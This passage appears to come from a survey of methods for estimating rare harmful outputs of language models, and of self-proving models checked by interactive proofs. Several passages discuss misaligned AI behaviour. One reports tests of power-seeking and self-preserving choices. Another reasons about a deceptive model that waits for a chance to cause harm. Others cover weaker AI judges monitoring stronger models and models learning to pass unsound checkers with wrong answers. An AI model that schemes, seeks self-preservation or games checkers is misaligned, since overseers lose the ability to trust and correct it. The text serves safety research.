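No test query succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time, but the forecast is that about one query in 540,000 will succeed more than half the time. This forecast depends heavily on the few highest scores. If the highest measured probability were 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, this two-point calculation would give 17 per cent instead of 32 per cent at 100,000 queries. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

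The method also forecasts the chance of at least one harmful answer over a whole deployment. This chance can be high even if each query carries little risk, because the risks add up over many queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team used small subsets of these to forecast results on larger ones. They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they also forecast with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones.

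| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method, average error in powers of ten | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

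An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, so the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal model. Underestimates are more dangerous here than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

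Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful statement, or a key word in it, because a developer can calculate that with little computing power. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts seem accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem will probably appear, but too rough to show that a risk is below a strict limit. They also covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. Forecasting a day's billion queries from 1,000 test queries would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it would be extremely expensive.

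### Estimates from the weights alone

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on the more basic question of whether analysing a network's structure can beat running it on random inputs. In a simple example from the Center's *Competing with sampling*, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and their product is 10^−18. Direct sampling would take about 10^18 runs. But if the conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

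The Center conjectures that an algorithm with a suitable explanation of a network's structure can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same computing time. Such an explanation could be as long as the network itself and meaningless to a human reader. The Center hopes developers could build it up during training, using roughly as much computation as training the network a second time.

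In May 2026 the Center's researchers proved a version of this for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network made of plain layers of units, with random weights and Gaussian inputs (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. It tracks the averages, the correlations and some measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve.

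For a network of fixed depth with n units in each layer, sampling provably takes about n times as long as the paper's method to reach the same accuracy, once n is large and the required error is small enough. The proof covers units that compute polynomials. In experiments with more common kinds of units, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling.

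The algorithm's advantage was greatest for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, it estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30 per cent. It continued to beat every alternative tested until the probabilities fell to around two in 100 million. With the same amount of computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695.

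These results concern untrained networks. Training gives the weights a structure that the algorithm would treat as random, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that handling this structure will require information about how training went. They also used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, which worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. If someone could extend the method to large trained networks, training could reduce the probability of a disaster that never occurs in the data.

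*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) improved in some respects on the earlier extrapolation method for trained language models. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a large set of typical activations, the numbers inside the network, and keeps the fraction that come closest to producing the target output. It then makes slightly altered copies of these and repeats the selection. If one in ten passes at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 10^−9. The altered copies are drawn from a fitted distribution, so the estimate is biased if the fit is poor.

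When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the older extrapolation on small one-layer and four-layer models of the same kinds that Wu and Hilton had used, and nearly tied with it on two-layer models. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on its use. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may not.

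Parulekar and Liu also criticize how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Some methods often returned an estimate of zero, which makes the score infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer with a real system wouldn't know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's score stays finite at zero, and the user can set its penalty for underestimates.

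None of these estimation methods has yet handled a long answer from a large model, and a former researcher at the Center doubts that any will. For example, someone might want to estimate the probability that a chatbot, prompted with ten random dictionary words, will write a hundred words that end in a death threat. Countless different answers could end that way, and if the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds.

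The Center accepts that accurate estimates are impossible to compute efficiently in general, since computing them would solve NP-hard problems. It argues that rough estimates may be enough to identify a model that causes harm deliberately, because a harmless model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident. A model waiting for an opportunity to cause harm would occasionally mistake a test for one, so its probability of catastrophe would be much higher. This argument seems reasonable for that kind of model, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs an actual failure rate.

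### Tails, inputs and judges

Forecasts from near misses assume that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the test set. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful answer, while every other query has an elicitation probability below one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98 per cent chance of missing the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores will show no sign of it. In 100,000 queries, the phrase will appear twice on average. This is another form of the two-input argument of Blumer and colleagues, and no method of extrapolating from the scores can avoid the problem. Inspecting the network's weights might reveal the trigger, if it leaves a recognizable trace there.

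The methods also depend on knowing which inputs the model will receive. Wu and Hilton defined their input distributions exactly, and Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users change their behaviour, sometimes in response to the model, and the estimates then become unreliable, just as a PAC guarantee no longer applies when the input distribution changes.

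Even if people keep using a model in the same way, the network may not contain the information needed to estimate how often it fails. Suppose a model fails only on prompts with three unusual properties, each found in one prompt in 5,000. All three occur together in eight prompts in a trillion if the properties are independent, but in one prompt in 5,000 if they always occur together. Only data about the prompts can show which rate is closer to the true one.

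A developer could instead try to reduce the estimated probability of harm over a distribution broad enough to include every possible prompt. But the prime factors of Christiano's 2,048-bit number would be so improbable under that distribution that making the model safe on prompts containing them would hardly change the estimate. The Center acknowledges this gap and hopes eventually to use whatever the model has learned about the inputs it will receive.

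Finally, estimating the rate of harmful outputs requires a person or system that can recognize harm. Ziegler and colleagues used human labellers, and Jones and colleagues often used a key word. For a model more capable than its reviewers, the Center suggests using a weaker but trusted AI system as the judge, given extra time and allowed to question the model and run experiments. If this judge overlooked nine in ten catastrophes at random, the estimate would be ten times too low but could still show that a model was dangerous. If the judge could never recognize a certain kind of catastrophe, the estimate for that kind would be zero, no matter how good the mathematics was.

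False alarms are also a problem. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, and one output in a billion is catastrophic, there are about a thousand false alarms for every catastrophic output. A developer who trained the model to lower the estimate would mostly be training it to avoid harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags. The Center has some ideas for distinguishing harmless outputs from outputs chosen to look harmless, but it hasn't made them a priority because it considers the estimation problem more likely to make the approach fail.

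## A model that proves each of its answers

Estimating how often a language model causes harm requires a judge that can recognize harm. If a judge could recognize every wrong answer, a user could check each answer as it arrived instead of relying on an estimate. Such a judge exists for some mathematical questions, because the model can supply a proof that a simple program can check.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, study models trained to prove each of their answers. In their example, a student named Bob is stuck on an algebra question, and a language model gives him the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average, so the model could still get every question like his wrong. Asking for an explanation may not help him judge the answer, since a model can explain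 a wrong answer persuasively.

### Completeness and soundness

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker that a claim is true. The checker is an efficient program that can make random choices. It asks the prover questions, then accepts or rejects the claim.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two graphs. The prover claims they are different, meaning that no relabelling of the vertices turns one into the other. Nobody knows how to write a short proof of this for every such pair. But the checker can secretly pick one of the graphs at random, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one it picked. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the graphs differ, but can only guess if they are the same apart from their labels. After 23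 rounds, the checker accepts a false claim with probability 2^−23, or about one in 8.4 million.

For a model's answers, the claim is that y is the correct output for the input x. A proof system needs two properties:

- Completeness: some honest prover always gets the correct answer accepted, for every input.
- Soundness: for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, the checker accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error.

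A trained model won't match the honest prover perfectly, so Amit and colleagues ask less of it. They call a model β-self-proving if

Pr over x from D [ the checker accepts the model's answer to x ] ≥ β

where the probability also covers the random choices of the model and the checker. The overall guarantee is therefore part worst-case and part average-case:

| Property | Inputs | Provers |
|---|---|---|
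| Completeness | Every input | One honest prover |
| Soundness | Every input and every wrong answer | Every prover, however powerful |
| Self-proving | Average under D | The trained model |

Soundness doesn't depend on D. It still holds if the inputs change after training, if an attacker chooses them, or if someone has tampered with the model. The model may then prove fewer of its answers, but the checker still rejects the wrong ones.

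Reducing the soundness error also takes little computation. If one run of a protocol has a soundness error of one half, 30 independent runs bring it below 10^−9, whereas the finite-class bound required about 27 billion examples for an average error that small. But the risk adds up over repeated attempts, so someone who submits ten million false claims to the graph checker should expect about one to pass.

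A model that proves a fraction β of its answers must be correct on at least a fraction β − s. An answer is accepted with probability β, and the probability that it is wrong and accepted is at most s, so the probability that it is correct and accepted is at least β − s. The converse fails, because a model can answer correctly without being able to prove its answer.

The soundness error s bounds the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, but the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong can be higher. If a model is always wrong, every answer the checker accepts is wrong. For a β-self-proving model, at most a fraction s/β of accepted answers are wrong, which is about 1.7 per cent when β is 60 per cent and s is 1 per cent.

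### Proving a greatest common divisor

Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. Its proof is the pair of numbers 1 and −1, which tells the checker that

1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53

The checker confirms this sum and that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53). Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger.

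In general, the model sends its answer y and an integer for each input. The checker multiplies each input by its integer, adds the results, and accepts if the total is y and y divides both inputs. No wrong answer can pass, so the soundness error is zero. For the inputs 212 and 159, the answer 51 fails because it doesn't divide 212. The answer 1 divides both inputs, but it has no proof because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

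An earlier version of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), reports an experiment with this checker. The model was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 6.7 million parameters. It worked on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and was tested on 1,000 pairs that were not in its training data.

| Training data | Correct | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
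| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, working and proofs | 98.6% | 96.7% |

When the training data contained only answers and proofs, the model gave a correct answer but no valid proof in 38.5 per cent of cases. The two numbers in the proof can take several steps to find. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, they are −11 and 13. The team therefore added steps from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with a remainder (46, 39, 7, 4, 3, 1), to the training data. The model writes these steps between its answer and its proof, and the checker does not receive them. With this change, out of 1,000 answers, about 967 came with a valid proof, 19 were correct but unproved, and 14 were wrong, all of which the checker rejected.

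The training data included only the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, up to a fixed limit. The models still proved more answers than they could have by solving only the pairs that the algorithm finishes within that limit, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

### Imitation and feedback

The experiment used transcript learning. An honest prover interacts with the checker many times, and the model learns to reproduce the accepted transcripts one token at a time. This requires an honest prover that is fast enough to run repeatedly, such as Euclid's algorithm.

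The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, doesn't need an honest prover. The model produces its own answers and proofs, the checker tests them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. A model whose proofs are almost never accepted learns almost nothing this way, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning and then switching to verifier feedback.

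They prove that transcript learning works under these conditions:

- The probability that the model exactly reproduces an honest transcript is a smooth, concave function of its parameters, so moving uphill always leads towards the best setting.
- Some setting of size at most B₂ reproduces honest transcripts with probability at least 1 − ε/2.
- The logarithm of each token's probability changes by at most B₁ per unit of change in the parameters.
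- The prover sends at most C tokens in any conversation.

The trained model then proves at least a fraction 1 − ε of its answers, on average over training runs, if the number of transcripts is at least

4 × (C × B₁ × B₂ / ε)²

Shorter proofs make learning easier, since halving C cuts the required number of transcripts to a quarter. The proof of this result applies a standard theorem about gradient ascent, which increases a function's value through repeated small steps. The verifier always accepts an honest transcript, so making the model more likely to reproduce one raises the lower bound on β.

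Concavity is the least realistic condition. A concave function that isn't constant eventually falls below zero, so a probability that varies can be concave only in a limited region, and neural networks generally don't satisfy the condition even there. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the small transformer learned so well. For the feedback method, the 2024 version proves only that each update points, on average, in a direction that increases the share of proved answers. If training goes badly under either method, the model proves fewer answers, but soundness still holds because it depends only on the checker.

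In *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) lists several language models trained since November 2024 with methods similar to verifier feedback, but notes that the checkers "have rarely been provably sound". A model trained against an unsound checker may learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

### Certifying the average instead

Other interactive proofs concern a model's average error. In 2021 Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, in which an untrusted learner proves that its hypothesis is good compared with others in its class. The user doesn't have to trust whoever did the training, but the hypothesis can still be wrong on a small share of inputs.

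*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies the idea to audits. A company claims that its model has a certain accuracy, and an auditor wants to detect whether the claim is wrong by more than some gap g. Working alone, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations, or 10,000 for a gap of 1 percentage point, ignoring constants. With the company's help, the auditor needs only about 1/g.

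In the simplest version, the auditor draws the 10,000 inputs and the company reports whether the model is right on each. The auditor checks that the reports match the claimed accuracy, then re-evaluates a random selection. If the company had to falsify 1 per cent of the reports to support its claim, 300 random checks would find at least one false report with 95 per cent probability, by the rule of three. This saves the most work when each evaluation needs an expert's time and inputs are easy to collect.

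The company and the auditor may also honestly disagree about whether an output is acceptable. If their scores differ by κ on average, the effective gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. With a gap of 5 percentage points and a disagreement of 1 point, the auditor needs about 56 evaluations instead of about 20, again ignoring constants. At a disagreement of 2.5 points, the effective gap is zero and the method no longer works.

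Couteau and colleagues also prove that the auditor can't manage with fewer than about 1/g evaluations, so certifying an error rate to within 10^−9 would still take about a billion. And a certificate of 90 per cent accuracy would leave Bob where he started. It could help a school decide which model to buy, but Bob needs a proof of the answer 42. (That proof also says nothing about other inputs, unlike the ACAS Xu proofs, which covered whole regions.)

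### Models and people as checkers

Many questions have no program that can check their answers, so researchers have tried using a second language model instead. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its choice with three to five smaller claims. The second model could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. The system reported an answer with high confidence only if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it.

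When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered graduate-level science questions and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its answers, 77 per cent of the answers met this standard, and 84.2 per cent of those were correct. A stricter pairing of two GPT-5.4 models met the standard on only 43 per cent of questions, but 97.6 per cent of those answers were correct. On a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, acceptance by some weak pairings was no useful guide to whether an answer was correct, and accepted answers could even be less accurate than rejected ones.

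Sedoc and colleagues state that formal soundness doesn't extend to such systems. Their figures are averages over test questions and over the arguments these models happened to produce. Soundness would require a limit on the chance that the checker accepts each wrong answer, even when the prover looks for the argument most likely to fool it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) defines soundness for a learned checker this way, but training against one adversary can't rule out a stronger one. The paper also proposes keeping the model that finds answers fixed and training a separate one to prove them. This could avoid the small loss of accuracy in the divisor experiment, where correct answers fell from 99.8 to 98.6 per cent.

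A person can be a sound checker if the task limits how often a false claim passes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what this requires. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). A person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of 0s and 1s and compare the results, which is much quicker than redoing the multiplication. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. Five tests would let through at most 3.1 per cent of wrong products if the person made no slips, and at most 3.3 per cent at the slip rate the paper assumes. Redoing the multiplication with the same total effort could let through up to 6.2 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions about human error, and redoing the multiplication also meets the paper's 5 per cent target if the full calculation is half as demanding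 as assumed.

Random checks work poorly when a claim may be false in just one place. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. Each random check misses the conflict 99 per cent of the time, so the organizer would need about 300 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, while going through the whole list would take only 100.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find a similar limit when human judgement defines what is correct. Their example is a long legal contract in which a person would have to judge every passage. Earlier work proved that no interactive proof can handle all such tasks with few human judgements, because the result may depend on every judgement. Chen and colleagues show that spot checks are enough when the result is "robust", meaning it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. They consider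 this a natural assumption, since people make mistakes anyway, and suggest making a task more robust by asking several people. But one clause can ruin a contract, so the assumption can fail in the cases where a rare error does the most damage.

### Unwritten rules and rejected answers

A sound checker needs a formal definition of a correct answer. Interactive proofs exist for many formally defined questions, including every yes/no question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. The pharmacist's unwritten rule has no formal definition, so no program can check predictions against it. A program could check a part that someone has defined, such as whether a dose is below a published maximum, but a proof of that part wouldn't show that dispensing the drug is safe.

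Even when a proof exists, the model may not find it. Shu and colleagues tested ten language models on 100 problems with formally sound checkers, including interactive ones with a soundness error of at most 2^−23. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 62 problems and GPT-5.6 Terra about 41. Sol passed an average of 21 of the 40 interactive problems. Some failures came from poor mathematical methods and others from mistakes in following the protocol or managing time. When an expert described how each interactive problem was built and suggested a strategy, Terra's passes on these problems rose from 9 to 22. The checkers rejected the failed attempts, so users would have received no answer but would not have been misled.

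How much a rejection matters depends on the alternatives. Bob can skip the question, and someone who needs a greatest common divisor can run Euclid's algorithm. Asking the model again is reasonable if s is tiny, though the checker might accept a wrong answer on any new attempt. An aircraft needs a safe default action, as it would with a learner that abstains. If a flight controller proved 96.7 per cent of its outputs and produced ten a second, the checker would reject one about every three seconds. Because β is an average, the rejections could all come after an engine failure, when the crew would have the least time to take over.
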